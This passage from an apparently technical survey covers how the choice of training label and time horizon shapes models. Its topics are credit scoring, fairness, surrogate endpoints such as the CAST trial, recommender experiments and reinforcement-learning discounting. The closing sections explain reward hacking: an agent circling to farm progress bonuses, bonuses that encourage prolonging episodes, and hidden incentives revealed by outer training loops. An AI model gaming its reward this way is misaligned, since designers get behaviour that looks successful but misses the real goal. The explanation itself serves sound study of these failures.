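- Ana misses three payments, starting in month 7, and is 90 days behind by month 10. She then catches up, pays $100 in late fees and finishes on time.
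- Ben makes 48 payments and then stops. The lender recovers nothing more.
- Cara pays off the whole loan after six months.

The last column below is the total each person pays minus the $10,000, ignoring the lender's own costs.

| Borrower | Default within 12 months | Default ever | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | $7,400 |
| Ben | no | yes | $3,800 |
| Cara | no | no | $1,200 |

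Under the 12-month label, Ben and Cara are equally good borrowers and Ana is a bad one. Under the "default ever" label, only Cara is good. Ranking by profit puts Ana first and Cara last. Ben is profitable despite his default because his payments had covered the original $10,000 by month 35.

A profit label also requires a choice about time. After six months, the lender can lend the money from Cara's loan to someone else. Her loan earned 2% a month while it lasted and Ben's earned about 1.4%, so Cara was the better customer if the lender could quickly find another borrower at the same rate.

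Training directly on lifetime profit would also mean waiting up to five years for each label. A lender can instead predict default and early repayment month by month, and calculate the expected profit from those predictions. Albanesi and Vamossy made a similar calculation from their default model. For a three-year loan at 15% interest, they estimated that lenders would gain about 3% by using the model instead of logistic regression. They also estimated that more accurate scores would save borrowers with low credit scores about 5% of their card balances in interest.

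### What the loan does to the borrower

Cheaper credit is a benefit, but none of these labels records whether the loan itself left the borrower better off. Ana may have used hers to train for a better job, or she may have gone without medical care to make up the missed payments. The lender's records would look the same in either case, and they can't show how she would have fared without the loan.

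Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, use the change in a borrower's credit score to study this effect. In their model, a bank lends to people whose scores are above a threshold. Let ρ be the probability that someone with a given score will repay. The bank's expected gain from the loan is

u₊ρ + u₋(1 − ρ),

where u₊ is its profit if the borrower repays and u₋, a negative number, is its loss if the borrower defaults. The expected change in the borrower's score has the same form:

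c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ).

In a later simulation, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) models a bank that gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 5 from a default. The borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. The bank breaks even when the probability of repayment, ρ, is 5/6 (83%), while the borrower's expected score change is zero when ρ is 2/3 (67%). When ρ is between these two values, a loan costs the bank money on average but raises the borrower's expected score.

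The next table applies the same values to 100 applicants. The last column shows how the average score of all 100 changes if the bank lends to everyone in that row and the rows above.

| Chance of repaying | People | Expected score change per borrower | Change in the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | +52.5 | +15.8 |
| 75% | 20 | +18.8 | +19.5 |
| 55% | 25 | −26.3 | +12.9 |
| 30% | 25 | −82.5 | −7.7 |

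A bank that maximises profit lends only to the 30 people in the first row. Lending to the next 20 helps the group further. If the bank also lends to the people in the third row, the group gains less than it would have under profit maximisation, and if the bank lends to everyone, the average score falls.

Liu and colleagues used this relationship to examine two fairness rules. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Liu and colleagues proved that either rule can raise or lower the disadvantaged group's average score, or leave it unchanged.

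Demographic parity is most likely to cause harm when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then sets its lending rate mainly to suit the larger group. If that rate were 75%, the group in the table would be worse off than with no rule. Equal opportunity can instead make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule. Both rules are more likely to help if the bank has been underestimating the group's scores, because it was then lending the group too little.

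Profit maximisation alone never lowers the group's average in this model. This result assumes that the bank profits only from loans that also raise the borrower's expected score. That assumption could fail when interest rates or fees are high, because a lender might then profit from people who are likely to default, as Ben's lender did.

### Limits of the model and later work

The model covers one round of lending. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that institutions usually know when they will next review a system, and that the wider economy may matter more over longer periods. The model also assumes that being refused a loan leaves a person's score unchanged on average, and that someone knows how much a loan changes scores.

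*The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) points out that the credit score in this example is itself a proxy for financial well-being. A borrower who sells the car she needs for work to keep up her payments raises her score but leaves herself worse off. The probability of repaying also depends on a label. In the US credit data that both Liu and colleagues and Valdrighi and colleagues used, a good borrower is one who did not fall 90 days behind on any account over 18 months.

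*FairSense* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which a group that starts with lower scores falls further behind over repeated rounds of lending. The strength of the loop depends on the approval threshold, which the lender controls, and on how far a default lowers a score, which the lender usually doesn't control.

Valdrighi and colleagues still model a single change in scores, but ask whether lending more can also benefit the lender when the same people apply again. They simulated 500,000 applicants and assumed that a refusal lowers a score by 50 points and repayment raises it by 75. Under a rule meant to reduce rejections in the group that had the most, the lender lost least on returning applicants when it cut the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to 580. Some borderline applicants had repaid their first loans and become safer customers. When repayment raised scores by 150 points,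 the best threshold was about 550.

These figures leave out the lender's extra losses on the first round of loans, so they don't show that lending more pays overall. The result also depends on the fairness rule. When the rule was to equalize rejection rates, which the lender could do partly by refusing more white applicants, giving weight to fairness only increased the lender's later losses.

Another of their simulations shows how a default label can hide harm to borrowers. Repayment added nothing to a score and default took away 150 points, so lending to more Black applicants lowered their average chance of repaying in future. The lender's decisions nevertheless became more accurate, because many of the people who had defaulted fell below the threshold and the lender correctly rejected them.

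## Training on a nearer outcome than the one that matters

Lenders use shorter-term labels mainly because they cannot wait years for every loan to finish. Even when the distant outcome is already on record, a model trained on a nearer one can predict it better, because the later part of the period may add more noise than information.

### When a shorter label predicts better

Song, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Label Horizon Paradox*, tested this on Chinese shares. They trained otherwise identical neural networks on returns over different periods. They then measured how well each network's predictions correlated with the same target return on later data.

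| Return to predict | Best return to train on |
|---|---|
| From one day's close to the next day's close | From the close to very early the next day |
| First 30 minutes of the afternoon session | The full 30 minutes |
| First 90 minutes of the afternoon session | An intermediate period |

Their explanation is that the market takes time to build the facts a model knows into prices, while unrelated news keeps moving prices at random. In their mathematical model, the return over δ minutes is a predictable signal multiplied by α(δ), plus noise whose variance grows in proportion to δ + δ0. If a linear regression trains on that return, its performance J(δ) on the fixed target satisfies, apart from a constant,

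ln J(δ) = 2 ln α(δ) − ln[α(δ)² + K(δ + δ0)].

J is the squared correlation with the target, as a share of what a model with perfectly estimated weights would achieve. The other symbols have these meanings:

- α(δ) measures how much of the signal has reached the price by minute δ. The first term, 2 ln α(δ), rises as more of the signal enters the label.
- K(δ + δ0) is the error that noisy labels introduce into the model's predictions. K is larger when there is more noise per minute or the model has more inputs, and smaller when there are more training examples.
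- δ0 allows for noise that is present in even the shortest returns.

The second term subtracts the logarithm of the predictions' total variance, which includes both signal and error. If K were zero, the two terms would cancel and every horizon would work equally well.

Suppose the target is a 60-minute return, α(δ) = 1 − exp(−δ/10), K = 0.01 and δ0 = 0.

| Training horizon, minutes | Signal in the label, α | Error, Kδ | J |
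|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 13 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The best horizon is about 13 minutes, when more than a quarter of the signal has yet to reach the price. Lengthening the label helps only while α′(δ)/α(δ) is greater than 1/[2(δ + δ0)], so the signal's proportional growth rate must be more than half that of the noise variance. K does not appear in this condition, so in this model extra data would not change the best horizon, but it would make the choice of horizon matter less. With ten times as many training examples, J would be 0.98 at 13 minutes and 0.94 at 60.

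Song and colleagues' method for choosing the horizon improved the average correlation for next-day returns in all ten network designs they tried, on each of three Chinese share indices. In one typical case, the correlation rose from 0.085 to 0.103. Training on a simple average of the returns at every horizon achieved about two thirds of that gain, reaching 0.097. The method made little difference to the 30-minute forecasts, as expected, and had mixed effects on the 90-minute correlations.

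This argument depends on noise building up over time, as it does in share prices. It may not hold for yes/no labels of rare events, because a shorter window usually leaves fewer positive cases to learn from, as in the Oregon juvenile data.

### Horizons that are hard to learn from

Distant labels can also make training harder. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies models that forecast one step ahead and use each forecast as the input for the next. Small errors can compound in such a model. An error that doubles at every step is about a thousand times larger after ten steps.

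Training on longer forecasts penalises these errors. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that a model fitted to a long horizon also forecasts well over short ones, while a model fitted to a short horizon may do badly over long ones. But they also proved that the error surface, which training descends, gets rougher as the horizon grows. The number of peaks and dips along a line across the surface grows with the horizon, exponentially for chaotic systems and linearly for repeating cycles.

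In experiments on simulated systems, climate data and share prices, the best training horizon was longer than one step but usually differed from the target forecast horizon. In a simulated food web, the best training horizon lengthened as computing time increased. A nearer label may therefore lose some of its advantage when a developer uses more computing time for training.

Another problem arises when the label summarises a long period but the inputs describe a single moment. A hospital might use one interview to predict what share of the next year a patient will spend with symptoms. Zhang (2026), in *The Label Defines the Timescale*, models each person's condition as a stable trait plus a fluctuating state. As the label's period lengthens, the fluctuations largely average out, so differences between people's labels increasingly reflect the trait.

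In one of Zhang's calculations, the label covers a period 14 times as long as the typical timescale of the fluctuations. Using one slightly noisy measurement, the best possible model explains 12% of the variation in labels if there are no stable differences between people, and about 36% if stable differences account for 35% of the variation in people's condition. In the second case, the model has mostly learned who is usually ill, although it may appear to predict when people will get worse.

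Repeating the measurement at the same moment adds little. In another calculation, without stable differences, 64 measurements at one moment explained 10% of the variation in the label, while 64 spread over the period explained 81%. A hospital that wants to notice when patients deteriorate may therefore need measurements spread over time, or a label that covers a shorter period, even if a yearly label gives a better accuracy score.

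### What the near label has to share with the distant one

Song and colleagues could safely train on a nearer return partly because they still had the distant return, which was their target. Their method repeatedly split 20 trading days in half. It trained the network on a weighted mix of near and distant returns from ten days, then adjusted the mix to reduce the network's errors on the target return in the other ten. The final test also used the target return.

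This check was not enough by itself. When the researchers started adjusting the returns' weights before the network had been trained, nearly all the weight went to the earliest returns, which were the easiest to predict. So they first had to train the network on an average of all the returns.

The near label also has to carry the same signal as the distant one. Song and colleagues' theory assumes that the facts that predict the early return also predict the target in the same proportions, which they describe as a deliberate simplification. If the predictable parts of the near return and the target instead have a correlation of c, J is multiplied by c². In the example above, the 13-minute label then beats the 60-minute label only if c is above 0.88, or above 0.98 with ten times as much data. If c is negative, the model ranks the shares backwards, and more data only makes it do so more consistently.

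Developers can estimate c, or compare the trained models, when they have records of the distant outcome, but they often have to choose a label before those records exist.

### Surrogate outcomes

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because a trial that waits for deaths or strokes can take many years. They often use a surrogate outcome instead, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. For example, a trial might measure blood pressure in place of strokes.

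The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for surrogates in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, Prentice wanted a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition is

h(t | S, Z) = h(t | S),

where h is the hazard of the true outcome, S is the history of the surrogate up to time t, and Z is the treatment group. Once we know someone's blood pressure, learning whether they took the drug should tell us nothing more about their risk of a stroke. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome.

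The next-day share forecasts meet a similar condition. Song and colleagues argue that the market absorbs the model's information almost immediately after it opens. Once we know the early return, the model's prediction therefore adds almost no information about the whole day's return.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that researchers can test the criteria only where they have recorded both the surrogate and the outcome. They then have to assume that the criteria also hold for the next drug, which may work differently.

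### The heart-rhythm drugs that raised the death rate

People who have many premature heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors had good reason to think that suppressing these beats would save lives. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, could suppress the beats. US regulators had approved flecainide in 1985 for a sustained fast heart rhythm, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

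The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether these drugs reduced deaths. The researchers included only patients who had at least six premature beats an hour and whose premature beats the drugs could suppress. They then randomly assigned 755 patients to one of the two drugs and 743 to a placebo. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* gives the deaths by cause after an average of ten months.

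| Cause of death | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problem | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Even deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, were more than twice as common among patients taking them. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early and then tested a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes the patients in that test as more likely to have serious rhythm problems. The researchers stopped that trial too because more patients died on the drug.

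Prentice's condition failed because the drugs affected survival in some way that the count of premature beats did not capture. The 1991 report could not identify the mechanism. Counting the beats for longer would not have fixed this, just as a longer window would not have made medical cost a measure of illness. A model trained to choose the treatment that best suppressed premature beats would have recommended the drugs that killed people.

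The CAST results apply to patients who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went too far when they applied the findings to people with other kinds of heart disease. A surrogate also failed in the ILLUMINATE trial. *Proceedings of the 3rd annual Acute Cardiac Unloading and REcovery (A-CURE) symposium* recounts that patients' levels of HDL, often called good cholesterol, rose in that trial, and so did their death rate.

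### Other ways for a surrogate to mislead

Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate but makes the outcome worse, even though a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome. This can happen even when the treatment has no dangerous side effect.

One cause is a third factor that influences both measurements. People with more free time watch more videos this week and are more likely to use the same service next year. Suppose 80% of people who watch ten hours a week are still users a year later, compared with 60% of those who watch five hours. If autoplay raises someone's viewing from five hours to six, a straight line through these figures predicts a 4-point increase in their chance of staying. But autoplay doesn't give anyone more free time. If free time explains the whole association, the true effect is zero, and if people find the feature annoying,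 it is negative. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that a strong correlation with the outcome is not enough to make a measurement a good surrogate for it.

An average can also hide which users gained and which lost. Suppose an app has equal numbers of light and heavy users, and a user's chance of returning next month depends only on how many times they open it each week.

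| | Weekly visits before a change | Chance of returning | Weekly visits after | Chance of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 2 | 70% | 1 | 40% |
| Heavy users | 10 | 95% | 13 | 96% |
| Average | 6 | 82.5% | 7 | 68% |

Average visits rise by a sixth, but far fewer people return. Prentice's main condition holds, because people with the same number of visits have the same chance of returning whether or not they experienced the change.

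*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- people with higher values of the surrogate have better outcomes;
- for any value of the surrogate, the treatment does not reduce the share of people above it;
- among people with the same value of the surrogate, those who had the treatment do at least as well as those who did not.

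The app fails the second condition, because fewer people now open it more than once a week. The video example can fail the third condition. Someone who watches six hours because of automatic play probably has less free time than someone who chose to watch six hours without it, and is therefore less likely to stay. Researchers need data on the distant outcome to check the first and third conditions.

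### Combining several early measures

A treatment may affect the outcome in several ways, so one early measure is unlikely to capture its full effect. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang therefore developed the surrogate index, which combines many early measures into a prediction of the distant outcome. A researcher first uses historical data to estimate

Ỹ = E[Y | S, X],

the average distant outcome Y among people with early measures S and starting characteristics X. In a new experiment, the researcher calculates Ỹ for each person and compares the averages of the treated and untreated groups. For the app, the index would convert each person's visits into a chance of returning before taking the average, so it would correctly predict the fall from 82.5% to 68%.

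*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this method. Treatment must be as good as random among people with the same X. Once S and X are known, treatment must provide no further information about the outcome, which is Prentice's condition applied to the whole set of early measures. The relationship between these measures and the outcome must also be the same in the historical data as in the experiment.

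Random assignment guarantees only the first of these. Adding more early measures makes the second more plausible, but an unrecorded factor such as free time may still have an influence. In CAST, an index based on premature beats and fitted to earlier patients would probably have predicted that the drugs saved lives.

The method can work well when a developer chooses the measures carefully. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), Yang, Eckles and colleagues used it to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should receive a discount. The discount cut the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks, which cost the newspaper about $15.50 for each subscriber who would have stayed anyway.

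Suppose a subscriber would stay for 20 weeks without the discount and 18 months with it. Over the first eight weeks, the newspaper earns $55 from her without the discount and $40 with it. Over 18 months, it earns $139 without it and $525 with it. A model trained on eight weeks of revenue would learn not to offer her the discount.

Yang and colleagues built their index from each person's revenue and reading over six months, and later compared it with actual revenue over 18 months. A targeting rule trained on the index earned significantly more than offering no discounts. Rules trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months showed no detectable improvement. The index rule earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than a rule trained on the actual 18-month revenue, but the 95% confidence interval ran from $24 less to $5 more.

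A rule based on an index built from only the first month of data did not detectably beat offering no discounts. The discount lasted eight weeks, so the first month ended before subscribers could react to the price going back up. Only 806 people received the discount in this experiment, which makes small differences between the rules hard to detect.

### Recommender systems and return visits

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products to show people. Clicks and watch time make convenient training labels because they arrive within seconds or minutes, but companies also want people to keep using the service for months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on this problem collected at a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The table shows some cases where the later results were the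 opposite of the early ones.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent people only the notifications it judged relevant | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
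| Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking for a random group of users | Posts shown up by about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |

In the last case, the quality measures, which included predictions of whether a post was clickbait, made the system slightly worse at getting people to look at posts in the first month but better at keeping them active two years later. A company that tested removing these measures for one month would have had a reason to remove them permanently.

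Something similar happened when Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant. People put more effort into refining their searches, which could look like higher engagement, but they gradually came back less often.

These experiments are good evidence that quality signals can improve long-term use. They don't show that people were more satisfied, because someone may return out of habit to a service they wish they used less. Return visits, like a user's rating at the end of a chat, are still a surrogate for lasting benefit.

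Reversals also seem to be uncommon. Most of the workshop's participants did not consider them a widespread problem and thought published work overstated them because surprising results attract attention. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months.

That figure is reassuring, but the two-month result includes the first two weeks, so some agreement is inevitable, as with overlapping follow-up windows in recidivism. A high rate of agreement is also easy to achieve if few changes are worth launching. If only 10 of the 200 were, a rule that rejected everything would agree with the later decision 95% of the time. The Netflix paper *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) does consider how many worthwhile changes the short tests would miss, and concludes that, under reasonable assumptions,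 the benefit of running more tests outweighs the loss of reliability. Neither finding shows what would happen over two years.

An effect can change in size over time without changing direction. On social media, according to Sigerson and colleagues' participants, a ranking change's effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, a one-week test would measure about 15% of it. If a change immediately reduced daily users by 0.2% but gradually added 1% along the same curve by improving quality, the net effect would be about −0.05% after one week and +0.68% after three months.

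Sigerson and colleagues report that it is often hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself, such as the number of daily users in the first week. Participants also preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to ones based only on patterns in ordinary user data. At Pandora, a music service, researchers compared several methods based on ordinary data with a 21-month experiment on advertising. The methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effects, and some got the direction wrong.

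Across many small experiments, chance differences between the test and comparison groups create a false relationship between early and later effects. If a test group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, for example, both its early and its later activity will be higher, even if the change has no effect. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the early effect in one half and the later effect in the other.

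A relationship learned from past experiments can also break when people start to optimise for the surrogate. One participant gave the example of a company where activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If a team then sends a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but the old relationship gives little reason to expect more activity on day 60. A ranking model trained on day-7 activity could cause a similar problem without anyone intending it, because training will reinforce whatever raises that activity, including methods the past experiments never tried.

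A permanent change to a ranking system also keeps affecting people after the early measurements end, so those measurements cannot capture its full effect. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that companies need at least some long-running experiments to check their surrogates. The long-running experiments companies already have are unrepresentative, because teams usually stop a test early when a change has a very large effect or is obviously harmful. Companies therefore have less evidence on how well a surrogate detects harmful changes than on how well it detects beneficial ones.

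## Discounting and episode length in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent, unlike a ranking model trained on day-7 activity, trains on the results of its own actions, so the horizon directly affects how it behaves.

### Return, discount factor and reach

At each step t, the agent observes a state, such as a robot's position, and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward r_t. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The return of an episode is

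G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗ r_t,

where γ is the discount factor. Training searches for a policy with a high expected G. In the simplest methods, the agent plays many episodes, and training makes an action more likely if an unusually high return followed it.

The horizon enters this calculation through the discount factor γ, which gradually shrinks later rewards, and through the end of the episode, which removes all rewards after it. A reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which roughly measures how many steps ahead rewards matter. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99, though about a third of the total weight still falls on rewards beyond that distance.

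Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or wait k steps for 10 points. Waiting gives the higher return if 10γᵏ > 1, which means k < ln 10 / (−ln γ). The limit is about 22 steps at γ = 0.9 and about 229 at γ = 0.99. The table shows what happens if the episode ends at step 50.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest worthwhile wait, no time limit | 21 steps | 229 steps |
| Longest worthwhile wait, choosing at step 0 of 50 | 21 steps | 50 steps |
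| Longest worthwhile wait, choosing at step 40 of 50 | 10 steps | 10 steps |
| Share of the total weight that lies after step 50 | 0.5% | 60% |

At step 0, the time limit makes no difference to the first agent, but it cuts the second agent's longest wait by more than three quarters. Any γ above about 0.955 leads to the same choices in this 50-step episode. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves more generally that, in tasks of finite length and under certain assumptions, some γ below 1 is high enough that its best policy is also best without discounting.

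Which of two options has the higher discounted return can also change more than once as γ rises. Suppose the left path gives 3 points now and 10 after 20 steps, and the right path gives 8 points after 5 steps. The left path has the higher return at γ = 0.5, the right path at 0.9, and the left path again at 0.99. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar choice between two paths.

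### Why designers use a shorter horizon than they want

A designer who cares about the next 100 steps may get better results by training with a horizon of 10 steps. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that first estimate how their environment works from limited data, then use that estimate to plan. They created 1,000 random problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short runs of experience. They judged every plan by its true return at a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. On average, the best γ for planning was well below 0.99 at every amount of data, and it rose with more data.

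The explanation is overfitting. A problem with 10 states and 2 actions has 1,024 possible policies. For a given set of rewards, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state can be best at γ = 0. As γ approaches 1, at least 256 can be best, depending on which states the actions lead to. The agent then has many more policies to choose from, and errors in its estimates can lead it to a bad one.

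Jiang and colleagues also proved a limit on the loss from planning with the shorter horizon. If h = 1/(1 − γ) is the reach used in planning and H is the reach the designer cares about, then with high probability

loss ≤ R(H − h) + 2Rh²√(L/2n).

R is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and L grows slowly with the number of policies that could be best. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it disappears when h = H. The second is the loss from planning with a faulty estimate. Because it grows with h², increasing h tenfold would take at least 10,000 times as much data to keep this term the same. The limit is a worst case and often far above the actual loss, so the experiments are better evidence of how much the horizon matters.

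According to *AdaGamma* (2026), research since 2020 has shown that a lower γ also helps prevent overfitting in several methods that learn without planning. *HaM-World* (2026) tested planning with a learned model of the environment on four control tasks. The best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% lower than at the method's usual horizon, because prediction errors compounded.

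These results resemble those from the share-price forecasts described earlier, where a nearer return made a better training label. In both cases, the researchers could tell that the shorter horizon was better because they also measured performance over the longer one.

A shorter horizon doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. At γ = 0.9, a reward 300 steps away has a weight of about 2 in 100 trillion. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) rules out lowering γ for such tasks.

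### Time limits that are not real endings

Training episodes often stop at a fixed step because restarting gives the agent more varied experience. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that a common way of handling these stops teaches the agent the wrong thing.

Many agents learn a value v(s) that estimates the return from state s onwards. After the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, training adjusts v(s) towards r + γv(s′). If a robot has fallen over and can't continue, there is no later reward, so the right target is r alone. Using r alone is a mistake if the robot was running well and the episode ended only because time ran out.

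Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and could run forever. At γ = 0.99, the true value at every step is 100. If training treats a limit of 200 steps as a real ending, the return from the last step is 1, and the average across all steps is 57. A robot that cannot see how much time is left will learn a compromise between these returns for states that look alike. This is the same error as recording the 787 recently released people as arrest-free because the data ended before their window did. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) calls it truncation bias in robot data, where assuming that timed-out attempts would never have succeeded makes a policy look worse than it is.

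Pardo and colleagues correct this by continuing to use r + γv(s′) at a time limit. They compared three agents on a small grid with a 50-point goal in one corner and a 20-point goal in the opposite corner. Agents lost 1 point per move, and every episode stopped after three steps.

| Agent | What it learned to do |
|---|---|
| Treats the time limit as a real ending, can't see the time left | Head for the nearest goal, even if it is too far to reach in time |
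| Treats the time limit as a real ending, can see the time left | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay still |
| Treats the time limit as an interruption | Head for the 50-point goal |

All three agents had the same reward rules, discount factor and three-step limit. The third agent learned routes longer than any of its training episodes because the state where one episode stopped was an early state in another. In a harder test, a simulated one-legged robot trained with this correction on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. The end of an episode therefore limits the training horizon only if the training method assumes that no reward follows it.

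Monthly hazard models do something similar when they combine data from the first year of new loans with data from the second year of old ones. Neither method can learn about a period that nobody observed. If the robot's battery always lasted 5,000 steps and every episode started with it fully charged, 200-step episodes would contain no evidence of what happens when it runs out.

Several later studies support the correction. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that it significantly improved results on simulated walking tasks, especially those where agents often reached the time limit, but noted that researchers often left this detail undocumented. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard practice for one broad family of methods.

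The problem has returned in training language models that reason at length before answering. Developers cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each response. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a cap of about 8,000 tokens initially cut off around 40% of one model's responses, which scored 0 as if they were wrong. *DAPO* (2025) points out that this can penalise sound reasoning just for being long, and tests leaving the cut-off responses out of training.

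Whether excluding cut-off responses from training helps depends on the token cap. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found a clear benefit at 8,000 tokens, a smaller one at 16,000 and almost none at 24,000. At 32,000, the model did better when training penalised cut-off responses. This is probably because a response still unfinished at that length is usually making no progress toward an answer, so counting it as a failure is mostly correct. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, similarly reports that most of the responses excluded at a cap of 20,000 were unproductive.

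### Rewards for progress

Another way to help an agent learn a long task is to give it a bonus for getting closer to the goal, but the agent may learn to collect the bonus without finishing. In a well-known example, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a destination rode in circles because it earned a bonus for moving closer and lost nothing for moving away.

Suppose a robot is three steps from a goal worth 2 points, γ is 0.9, and each step closer earns a bonus of 1. Walking straight to the goal gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 in bonuses and 1.62 for the goal, a return of 4.33. Stepping forwards and backwards forever earns 1 point every second step, a return of 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26, so the best policy under these rewards never reaches the goal.

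Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. When we add up the discounted bonuses over an episode of T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions cannot change.

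For the robot, the potentials on the direct route are −3, −2, −1 and 0, so the bonuses are 1.2, 1.1 and 1. Their discounted total is 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3. If the robot steps forwards once, backwards once and then forwards three times, the bonuses are 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, and their discounted total is again 3. The detour only delays the 2 points for the goal, so the direct route is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus based on moves between states can change the best policy in some environment.

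The cancellation depends on how the episode ends. If training stops an episode at step 50 with γ = 0.99 and doesn't set the final potential to zero, about 60% of that potential stays in the return. An agent could then gain by being near the goal at step 50 instead of taking a slower route that would eventually reach it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential must be zero in the final state to prevent this.

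A potential is similar to the surrogate index in that it puts a forecast of later results into an early reward. If Φ(s) equaled the best expected return from each state, the agent could choose correctly from its next reward alone. But a bad surrogate can permanently change what a model learns, whereas errors in a potential cancel out over the episode.

The agent may still learn badly during training. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid while seeing only nearby squares. In all 20 runs with a simple bonus for getting closer to the goal, the agent failed to learn the task, and it looped in almost every test. Using a potential based on the same straight-line distance removed most of the problem. But on a grid with lava, 53% of early training episodes with the potential ended in the lava, compared with 23% with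 no bonus.

The lava deaths happen because the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. Stepping into lava raises the potential from a negative number to zero, which gives a larger immediate bonus than a step towards the goal. The bonuses still add up to the same amount over a whole episode, so the best policy avoids the lava, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this. A potential based on the shortest safe path made learning faster on the lava grid. When the agent had a narrower view and there was no lava, however, 3 of 10 runs using this potential never learned the task, while every run without a bonus did.

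Designers do not always use the safe form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the rewards language models wrote for its experiments lack that guarantee, and that bonuses given at every step can encourage an agent to prolong an episode.

### Outer training loops

Setting γ to 0 should make an agent ignore everything after its next reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this can fail when a second training process selects among agents. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and revealed if training leads the learner to pursue it.

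Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

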